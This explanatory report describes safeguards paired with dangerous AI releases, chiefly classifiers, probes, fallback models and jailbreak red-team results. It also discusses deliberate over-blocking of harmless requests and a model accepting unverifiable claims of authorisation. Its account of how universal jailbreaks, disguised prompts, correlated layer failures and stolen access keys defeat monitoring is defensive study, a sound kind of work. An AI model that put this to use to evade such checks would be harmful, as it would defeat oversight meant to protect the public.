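# Protective systems released with dangerous AI models

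## What does it mean to release a dangerous model with its own protection?

Some AI models can help people break into computer systems or develop biological and chemical weapons. The same abilities are useful to security engineers and medical researchers, so developers have reasons to release these models anyway. They release them with protective systems, which are any technical or organisational measures against misuse. Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm. A protective system may be software that blocks dangerous requests, a check on who the user is, a tool that recognises a model's output, or a programme that gives defenders a new capability before anyone else.

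On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organisations that defend widely used software and infrastructure. Both cost the same and run on the same trained parameters, but they differ in their safeguards, the protective systems that apply to the use of the model itself. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that judge whether a request is likely to be harmful. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, a handover usually called fallback, and the user gets a notice. The first users of Mythos 5 work without the cyber safeguards.

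Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the release, reports a test of how much ability the safeguards hold back. Each model received crash records from version 147 of the Firefox browser and had to turn one into a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to run an attacker's code. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%). Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%. The test environment lacked the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so neither figure is a success rate against a browser in ordinary use. On another exploit-writing benchmark, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns, though nobody in those runs was trying to evade them.

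In less than three months, Anthropic went from holding that no existing safeguards were sufficient to selling the model to everyone, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It later suspended both versions of the model, then restored them. In August it cut the biology blocks on the public version, Fable 5, by about 85%, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The November successors still share one model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic says there are about 55% fewer blocks than in version 5.1 and that the safeguards are as robust as before (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

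### Uplift, dual use and jailbreaks

Whether a model is dangerous depends on its uplift, the ability it adds to an attacker beyond what existing tools and information provide. Researchers measure uplift by comparing how people perform with and without the model. In one of Anthropic's trials, seven chemists with doctorates planned a novel chemical attack with the model's help, three did so with only the internet, and outside experts graded the plans. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet-only group. Ten participants are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, and no one carried out the plans, which had problems of physics and scale that the model could not solve.

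Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 provides no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8, because flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. Using another Anthropic model as the baseline does not show how much Opus 4.8 itself helps an attacker who would otherwise use a search engine.

A capability or request is dual use when it can serve both harmful and legitimate ends. Nearly all cybersecurity capabilities are dual use because, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) points out, finding and fixing a flaw takes the same skill as exploiting it. In a subtler case from biology, Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, using a harmless virus that carries gene therapies into cells. Its Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without specific training for the task. This skill could help improve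 gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

Because of dual use, a safeguard broad enough to stop attackers will also stop some honest users. A classifier produces a false positive when it blocks a harmless exchange and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw a fallback or refusal on roughly 8 to 9% of tasks, mostly scientific ones. The two figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many tasks, and neither separates justified blocks from mistaken ones. Averages also don't show which users are affected most. One medical physicist complained of being unable to use the model at all because the word "nuclear" comes up constantly in that line of work.

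Jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A task-specific jailbreak unlocks one piece of work, while a universal jailbreak unlocks most or all of the harmful tasks in a domain. Universal jailbreaks are far more valuable to attackers, who don't have to start again for each task. Developers look for jailbreaks through red-teaming, in which they authorise people or automated systems to attack a safeguard so that they can measure and improve it. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, so it aims to make them take enough time and resources that they can be caught before anyone uses them at scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by international experts, developers have made their models harder to attack, but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

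### Three kinds of pairing

Safeguards around the model are the most familiar kind of protection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, sorts them by function. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, run classifiers over requests and answers, or restrict who may use which capability. Most of these measures work best while the developer controls access to the model. They also apply only to that model, and the Forum warns that they may become obsolete once other developers train equally capable models without safeguards.

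Detectors work on what the model has already produced. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives the example of watermarking, which adds a hidden mark to AI-generated content so that software can trace it later. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum points to screening by companies that make DNA to order, which can check orders for dangerous sequences before filling them. This screening has wider reach than watermarking, which requires somebody to have added the mark, because it examines the order itself, regardless of which model, if any, helped design it.

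Early access helps harden the targets of an attack by giving defenders a head start, a period in which they can use the capability to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have it. Anthropic began this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave an earlier Mythos model to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Its Cyber Verification Program now offers vetted security teams three tiers of trusted access, in which some of a model's safeguards are lifted. The release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 therefore combined two kinds of pairing, giving the public a model with safeguards and selected defenders a stronger tool for hardening their systems.

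### Two meanings of "offset"

The claim that protection "offsets" misuse can mean that the protective systems cut misuse to a negligible level, or that misuse continues but the defensive benefits of the release outweigh the remaining harm. These two claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a release when the other is false.

Anthropic's own assessment of biological and chemical risk falls short of the stricter meaning. The company treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help with known weapons, and judges that its mitigations make the catastrophic risk from them "low but still not negligible". It considers the risk from novel weapons low but higher than for any previous model, with significant uncertainty. A safety team can work towards the stricter standard by testing safeguards and estimating what gets past them.

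The looser meaning is the more natural one in cybersecurity. Anthropic's argument that defenders need the most powerful capabilities to secure their systems considers the benefit of a release as well as its risk. Testing that argument requires an estimate of how many attacks the defenders prevented, which tests of a classifier can't provide. Safeguards reduce the risk, but they also reduce the benefit whenever a false positive stops a security engineer.

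The looser meaning also raises a moral difficulty, because the gains and losses fall on different people. A browser maker with a large security team can repair its flaws in the first week, while a small hospital that runs old software is attacked. A net benefit overall does not compensate the hospital. If the possible harm is a pandemic, it is doubtful whether any amount of repaired software should be weighed against it.

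### How much harm remains

The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to turn tests of safeguards into estimates of residual risk. A simple estimate of that sort multiplies four quantities:

**remaining harm = attempts × chance of getting past the safeguard × added harm if successful × share not stopped later**

An "attempt" here is one attacker's whole effort, however many prompts it takes. This matters because attackers can try again. If each prompt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 100 prompts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. "Added harm" means harm due to uplift, so it excludes damage the attacker could have done without the model.

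The table works through two cases over one year. All the numbers are invented.

| | Online fraud | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100,000 | 20 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguard | 1% | 0.1% |
| Added harm if successful | $5,000 | $1 trillion |
| Share not stopped later | 50% | 5% |
| **Expected remaining harm** | **$2.5 million** | **$1 billion** |

The pandemic case has 5,000 times fewer attempts than the fraud case, a safeguard that fails a tenth as often, and better protection afterwards, but its expected harm is still 400 times larger. To bring that harm down to the level of the fraud case through the safeguard alone, the developer would have to cut the chance of a bypass from one in 1,000 to one in 400,000. The developer would also learn little from experience, because these numbers imply a catastrophe about once in a thousand years. The first decade would almost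 certainly pass without one, whether or not the estimate was right.

Each kind of pairing acts mainly on a different factor. Safeguards lower the chance that an attempted attack gets past them, and identity checks may also discourage attempts. Detectors help stop more of the attacks that do get past. Early access for defenders lowers the added harm, because an exploit is of little use once the flaw is repaired. This is the case for defence in depth, which uses several layers so that one failure does not let an attack through.

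The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, a condition that the Frontier Model Forum also stresses. The 0.1% in the pandemic case could come from three filters that each miss one attack in ten. If a single disguise gets past all three, the true chance of a bypass is 10% and the expected harm rises to $100 billion. The factors also change over time. If a universal jailbreak becomes public, every attacker's chance of a bypass can rise towards 100%, and the number of attempts will probably rise too. If a rival model has the same abilities and no safeguards, the first model adds almost no harm, but nobody is safer because attackers use the rival instead.

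### Differential technology development

The idea that protection should arrive before danger predates these products. Nielsen (2024) traces the term "differential technological development" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a general approach for governments, funders and companies. It proposes that they look at a whole set of technologies and influence the order in which those technologies arrive, delaying or halting the ones that increase a risk and advancing the ones that reduce it.

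Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, which draws on the same work, describes three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, defensive technologies reduce its harm without modifying it, and substitutes deliver the same benefit at less risk. Refusal training is a safety technology, repaired software is a defensive one, and a weaker model that answers flagged requests is a rough substitute. Sandberg has more hope for speeding up protection than for bans, which tend to fail when a technology is cheap, easy to spread and widely wanted.

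Fable 5 only partly fits this approach. Its safeguards and its dangerous capabilities reached the public on the same day, though the defenders in Project Glasswing had a lead of about two months. Sandberg also expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict, and a large AI model is clearly one. However, according to the working-paper version of *Differential technology development* (2022), the approach can still be useful when a harmful technology has already spread widely.

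One of Sandberg's examples concerns protection that users find a nuisance. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks meant to prevent unauthorised use. Military resentment delayed their introduction for years, and the codes may have been deliberately set to strings of zeros.

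## How does a protective system detect and block misuse?

Suppose a customer of a commercial AI model asks how to purify a restricted chemical. The company has several chances to stop this. It can check who the customer is, train the model to refuse, screen the request and the answer automatically, review the conversation later, and close the account.

### The path of one request

Most customers do not have to prove who they are. Business Today (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had begun asking for an identity document and a live selfie, but only in a small number of cases where a user's activity suggested fraud or abuse. Organisations that need sensitive answers for legitimate work go through a stricter check. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company manually reviews their legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information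 security before giving them access without the real-time classifiers.

The next obstacle is the model itself, which its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. This training is weak on its own. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that widely known universal jailbreaks could get past the refusals of most AI models then in use.

Classifiers screen the request and the answer while the model is working. When a classifier flags something, the system can stop the answer or, as with Fable 5, hand the request to a weaker model. Fable 5's classifiers extend the ones Anthropic ran on earlier models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal computations and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. Another OpenAI system scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe output in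 real time.

Some misuse is visible only later, for example when a person spreads a project over many conversations that each look harmless. OpenAI runs automated systems that search for patterns across conversations. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers over past traffic. These can be more accurate than the real-time classifiers because no user is waiting for them to finish. Anthropic keeps traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly for this purpose. It also pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.

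Finally, the company can ban the account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the same period, users filed 398,000 appeals and the company reversed 42,000 bans. The number of bans covers every kind of policy breach, including use from countries where Anthropic offers no service, so it does not show how many accounts were banned for dangerous misuse. A ban does little to stop someone who can open another account.

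### How Anthropic builds its classifiers

Anthropic calls its method Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that describes which content to block and which to allow. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the method, which has four steps:

1. Staff write the rules. Harmful categories might include purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones might include explaining school chemistry. Without the harmless categories, the classifier would block far too much.
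2. A language model without refusal training writes requests that fit the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any accidental refusals.
3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The team adds a pool of harmless text from contractors.
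4. The team trains two language models on the result. The input classifier reads the request, and the output classifier reads the answer as it grows.

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer there. Users can therefore start reading before the whole answer has been written and checked. However, the classifier's estimate is based on an incomplete answer, and the system cannot resume an answer once it has stopped it.

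Written rules are quick to change. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic rewrote the constitution of Fable 5's biology classifier to describe harmless uses in more detail. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company then took comments from experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. These steps produced the 85% cut in biology fallbacks, although the classifier still blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin.

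### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, they invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding one jailbreak that made the model answer ten forbidden questions.

To grade the attempts, the team had a model without safeguards answer the same questions, then listed the key details in its answers. A jailbroken answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high on that list as the unguarded model did. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained successful answers to all ten questions, and nine contained successful answers to more than six. When the team required as much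 detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained more than five.

The prototype was not usable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of harmless categories, this time for chemical weapons only. In tests with synthetic jailbreaks instead of human attackers, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%. They added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post announcing the work, reports that this increase was not statistically significant.

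In the announcement, Anthropic also invited the public to try to make a demonstration version answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four people did over the next two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

These tests were easier than a real attack in that participants learned from a grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker without expertise would have to try the instructions out. But the participants, who worked part-time for a few weeks for a $15,000 prize, may have put in less effort than a well-funded group would.

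### Reading the answer together with the request

Further testing showed that using two separate classifiers was a weakness, because the output classifier could miss harm that was apparent only when the answer was read with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the request and then repeatedly checks the answer, as it is generated, in the context of that request.

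The attacks that exploited this weakness also made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but when Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks, it scored 32% with one and 49% with the other. A classifier may therefore make the answers an attacker gets less useful even when the attacker evades it. However, the size of the loss varied a good deal, and the researchers expect attackers to find methods that degrade the answers less.

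The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the pair it replaced. To bring this down, the team built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a costly one. The cheap classifier cost about a third as much to run and escalated roughly 10% of traffic. If the costly classifier takes 1 unit of computation per exchange, the average cost is:

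**cost = cheap stage + share escalated × costly stage = 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units**

The cascade therefore uses less than half the compute of running the more compute-intensive classifier on everything. The lighter stage accounts for about 77% of the cascade's compute (0.33 out of 0.43) because it runs on every exchange, so further savings had to come mainly from that stage.

A cascade reduces false positives because both classifiers usually have to agree before the system blocks anything. It does not reduce false negatives in the same way, because a harmful exchange that the first classifier passes never reaches the second, more compute-intensive one. If each stage independently caught 90% of harmful exchanges, the cascade would catch only 81%. The team therefore set the first classifier to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal test data and accepted many false alarms, which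 only use some extra computation.

### Linear probes

The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe. When a language model processes text, it calculates large sets of numbers, called activations, at each token. The model discards most of them once it has produced its output. A probe is a very small classifier that reuses them. It multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

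**pₜ = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)**

Here pₜ is the estimated probability, at token t, that the exchange is harmful. The activations are ψₜ, the learned weights are W, and the constant is b. The function σ, defined as σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into a probability. For example, z = −4 gives about 2%, and z = 3 gives about 95%.

Two additions made the probe much better. During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not cause a whole exchange to be flagged. They also gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. Otherwise, when an exchange began innocently and later turned harmful, the probe would have learned to treat the opening as suspicious too.

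Probes add very little computation because they use activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

In the final system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second-stage classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the classifier 45%. Because the probe takes almost no computation, the average falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43 units. This matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

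### What the 2026 figures show

Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Computation (older pair = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
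| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 |

The team measured the last version's 0.05% flag rate on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For its headline claim of a 40-fold cut in computation, the team compared this version with the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four. Compared with the older pair, the cut is about 29-fold. The drop in refusals depends even more on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. Compared with the 0.073% that the team measured for its own version of the older system, the drop is about a third. Both intermediate versions refused slightly less than the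 final one.

The vulnerability rates are based on very few discoveries. Red-teamers attacked the final version for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. At the older system's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced three or four. If the two systems were equally robust, chance would favour the new one by at least this much about one time in seven. The team also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns. The figures are consistent with an improvement in robustness, but they are much better evidence that the system became cheaper to run without becoming obviously weaker.

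No participant found a universal jailbreak in the final version, meaning one that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. The two-classifier cascade gives reason for caution about this result. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak in that version either, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. An abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, describes what appears to be this cascade as the "production-grade" system, with the same 5.4-fold saving and 0.036% refusal rate.

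### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

At the same time, Google DeepMind was developing probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks rather than weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that read only the user's prompt, while Anthropic's also monitor the model's answer. Cyber misuse is hard to detect because so many requests could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes.

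Their main finding was that averaging a probe's scores over a whole prompt works badly when the prompt is long. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, such as the entire code of a large program. A simple linear probe that averaged its scores this way missed 99% of the attacks hidden in such prompts, because a harmful passage of 500 tokens makes up less than 0.1% of the average over 900,000 tokens. The team instead designed probes that score a prompt by its most suspicious short passage. The design they chose averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, and it missed only 3% of the long attacks. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

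Like Anthropic, the team combined a probe with a more expensive classifier, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to look for misuse. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the options the team compared. On its own, the chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, against 2.0% for Flash, so its advantage is mainly its lower price.

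The chosen probe's weighted error of 2.6% understates how often it missed some kinds of attack, because the team counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe missed 42% of harmful requests that another Gemini model had rewritten to disguise them, while Flash missed 21%. On a set of known jailbreaks, the probe did better than Flash, missing 2.4% compared with 8.7%.

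These results only partly support Anthropic's explanation of why probes help, which is that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. In the Gemini tests, reading the activations helped against some attacks and hurt against others. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google has nevertheless deployed probes of this kind with Gemini, where they can stop less persistent attackers with little extra computation.

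### Why most flags are false alarms

The heavy penalty for false alarms makes sense because misuse is rare. At Anthropic's 0.05% flag rate, the classifiers would flag 50,000 exchanges on a service that handles 100 million. The number of correct flags depends mostly on how much misuse there is.

Suppose that one exchange in 100,000 is real misuse, or 1,000 in 100 million, and that the classifiers catch 95% of them. Then 950 of the 50,000 flags are correct and the other 49,050, about 98%, are false alarms, even though the system wrongly stops only about one harmless exchange in 2,000. False alarms would make up 99.8% of flags if misuse were ten times rarer, and 81% if it were ten times more common. These rates of misuse are invented, because the published flag rate does not separate correct flags from mistaken ones.

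The example shows why a company should respond differently at different layers. Stopping an answer or sending the request to a weaker model is acceptable on weak evidence, because a mistake does the user little harm. If every flag belonged to a different person, banning users on the same evidence would punish about 50 innocent people for each guilty one.

Later review can improve these odds. Suppose a more powerful classifier re-examines the 50,000 flagged exchanges, keeps 95% of the real cases and dismisses 99% of the false alarms. About 1,400 exchanges remain, and roughly two thirds of them are real cases. Human investigators can manage that number, whereas reading all 50,000 at five minutes each would take them more than 4,000 hours.

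Repeated flags on one user are stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag, but weaker than they appear, because false alarms recur for the same people. A toxicologist, for example, may trigger the classifier every working day for the same innocent reason. If false alarms struck users at random, an innocent person would almost never collect ten of them.

### When layers fail together

The review in the last example worked because the second classifier recognised mistakes that the first had made. Defence in depth depends on the same condition. Sharma and colleagues compare their layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, stacked so that one slice covers the holes in another. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks let only 0.1% through if they fail independently, as in the earlier pandemic example. In general, the calculation is:

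**share missed by all = share missed by A × share of those missed by B × share of those missed by C**

Layer B only has to catch the attacks that get past layer A, but those are likely to be the difficult ones. Suppose that 5% of attacks use a disguise that defeats all three layers, and that each layer independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Tested alone, each layer would miss about 10% of attacks. Together, the three would miss slightly more than 5%, about 50 times the 0.1% expected from multiplying their individual miss rates. Adding a fourth layer that misses the same disguise would barely lower the combined rate.

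Sharma and colleagues measured their layers in sequence, using a sample of prompts from the 2025 bounty programme. With no protection, 16% of the prompts produced a sufficiently harmful answer. This figure was probably low because the participants had altered their questions to get past the safeguards. Refusal training reduced it to 14%, the input classifier then reduced it to 2%, and the output classifier to 0.5%. The output classifier missed a quarter of the harmful answers that reached it. Testing whether its failures are independent of the earlier layers' failures would require comparing that quarter with its miss rate on all the attacks. The participants wrote these prompts for one particular system, so the layers could perform differently against a new attack.

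Layers are more likely to fail independently if they work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers' scores on the same jailbreak attempts. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and it used less compute. The team chose the weights for each combination using the same data as the comparison, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they are. But equal weights did almost as well, so the choice of weights is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

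The probe and the classifier still share a source of error, because both learned from examples based on the same constitution. If the constitution does not cover a kind of misuse, both may miss it. Refusal training and human review could catch such a case if they are based on different judgements about what is harmful.

Some failures remove a layer altogether. Because of an error, the software around the classifier kept sending users up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer, which made one report in the 2025 bounty programme look like a universal jailbreak. Someone who steals an access key from a vetted organisation gets past the account checks and also gains the organisation's exemption from the real-time classifiers, so Anthropic monitors how these organisations use the model and looks for leaked keys.

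Failures can also be linked from one question to the next. Anthropic designed its safeguards on the assumption that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to show why this helps the defender. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of succeeding at all ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, the steps are no longer independent. In the public demonstration of February 2025, a single universal jailbreak was enough for all eight questions.

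## Who should be blocked when the same request can help attack or defence?

Classifiers work from the text of an exchange, which often does not show whether a request is harmful. For example, a tester hired by a hospital might paste in the code of its booking system and ask for a working attack on the login page, but a thief might send the same request. Anthropic considers such work routine for security professionals, and says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The request is not reliable evidence of either, because a thief can claim to have been hired.

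Biological research can also help both attack and defence. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. Anthropic points out that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A rule against growing pathogens or isolating toxins would have prevented the development of both live vaccines and captopril.

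*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that safety systems that do consider context usually take it from the user's own words, which makes it easy to fake. In a later audit that supports this, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the September 2026 version of its restricted model, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the less capable Claude Opus 5 did.

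### Four categories of cyber use

After restoring Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, Anthropic published the four categories it trains its cyber classifiers to tell apart. Penetration testing, in the second row, means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
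| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, installing patches, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

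The prohibited category covers activities that offer attackers much more than they offer defenders. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the techniques involved, such as evading detection software, but blocks these techniques anyway because they can do so much harm.

The line between the two dual-use categories depends on what other models can do. If a rival company releases a model that can find a certain kind of flaw, using Fable 5 to look for flaws of that kind becomes low-risk, even though Fable 5 has not changed. This follows from the idea of uplift, but the rule is hard for a classifier to apply because people may not know how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it.

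Anthropic set a simpler rule for Fable 5.1. Anyone may use the model to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but the classifiers block the same search in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Anthropic reasons that attackers often have only the compiled program, while defenders have the source. This reasoning is weaker for open-source software, because anyone can read its source code.

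### The safety margin

Developers can set a classifier to block exchanges at a lower estimated probability of harm. This widens the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests they deliberately block. Anthropic set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

The table shows the trade-off for 10,000 security requests, of which 100 are harmful. All the numbers are invented.

| | Wide margin: block at 20% or above | Narrow margin: block at 60% or above |
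|---|---|---|
| False negatives (harmful requests let through) | 2 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| False positives (harmless requests blocked) | 990 of 9,900 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Share of blocks that are mistaken | 91% | 52% |

The wide margin stops eight more harmful requests than the narrow one but blocks 891 more harmless ones, or about 111 for each extra harmful request it stops. It is worthwhile only if allowing one harmful request does more damage than 111 mistaken blocks. That may be the case when the request is for a step towards a pandemic pathogen, but may not be when it is to scan a website.

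Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it considered misuse in biology potentially catastrophic. It expected to block many harmless questions, but waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. A company that reports fewer blocks may have improved its classifier or accepted more false negatives, and readers cannot tell which from the number of blocks alone.

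### Fallback to a weaker model

Fallback makes a false positive less costly than a refusal would. But an attacker whose request the classifier flags gets the weaker model's help too. If the system hands over every flagged request, the attacker's chance of success is:

**success rate = share missed × stronger model's rate + share flagged × fallback model's rate**

The Firefox exploit test described earlier shows how much the choice of fallback model matters. According to Anthropic, with safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 98.0% of trials, Opus 5 in 52.4%, and the older Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Suppose a classifier flags 99% (an invented figure) of attempts on Mythos 5.1 and sends them to the fallback model. With Opus 4.8 as the fallback, the overall success rate is 0.01 × 98.0% + 0.99 × 8.8%, or about 9.7%. With Opus 5 it is about 52.9%, and a perfect classifier would reduce it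 only to 52.4%. The fallback model's own safeguards would lower these rates.

A model can also be a suitable fallback for one task but not for another. In Anthropic's test on open-source software, Opus 5 found a flaw in 79.4% of trials and Mythos 5.1 in 78.7%, so switching from Mythos 5.1 to Opus 5 would not hinder someone looking for flaws. But Mythos 5.1 was better at exploiting them. It earned the top score, for taking control of a program's execution, 17 times, while Opus 5 earned it four times.

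Anthropic therefore uses different fallback models for different subjects. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 passes cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. According to the newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 also passes its flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 but answers biology questions itself, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field.

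The next-best model soon becomes strong too. In one test, Opus 5.5 without safeguards rediscovered 81.3% of known vulnerabilities, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Keeping an old model as the fallback avoids this problem, but honest users then lose more from each false positive as the main model improves.

### How Anthropic adjusted the blocks in 2026

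At the June launch, Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model safely and quickly. The Hacker News (2026) noted that Anthropic's figure of fallbacks in under 5% of sessions includes justified ones, so it is an upper limit on disruption rather than a false-positive rate.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable 5 returned from its June suspension on 1 July with a new classifier aimed at the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Patients could then ask about symptoms and test results with far fewer interruptions, and clinicians got more help with their work.

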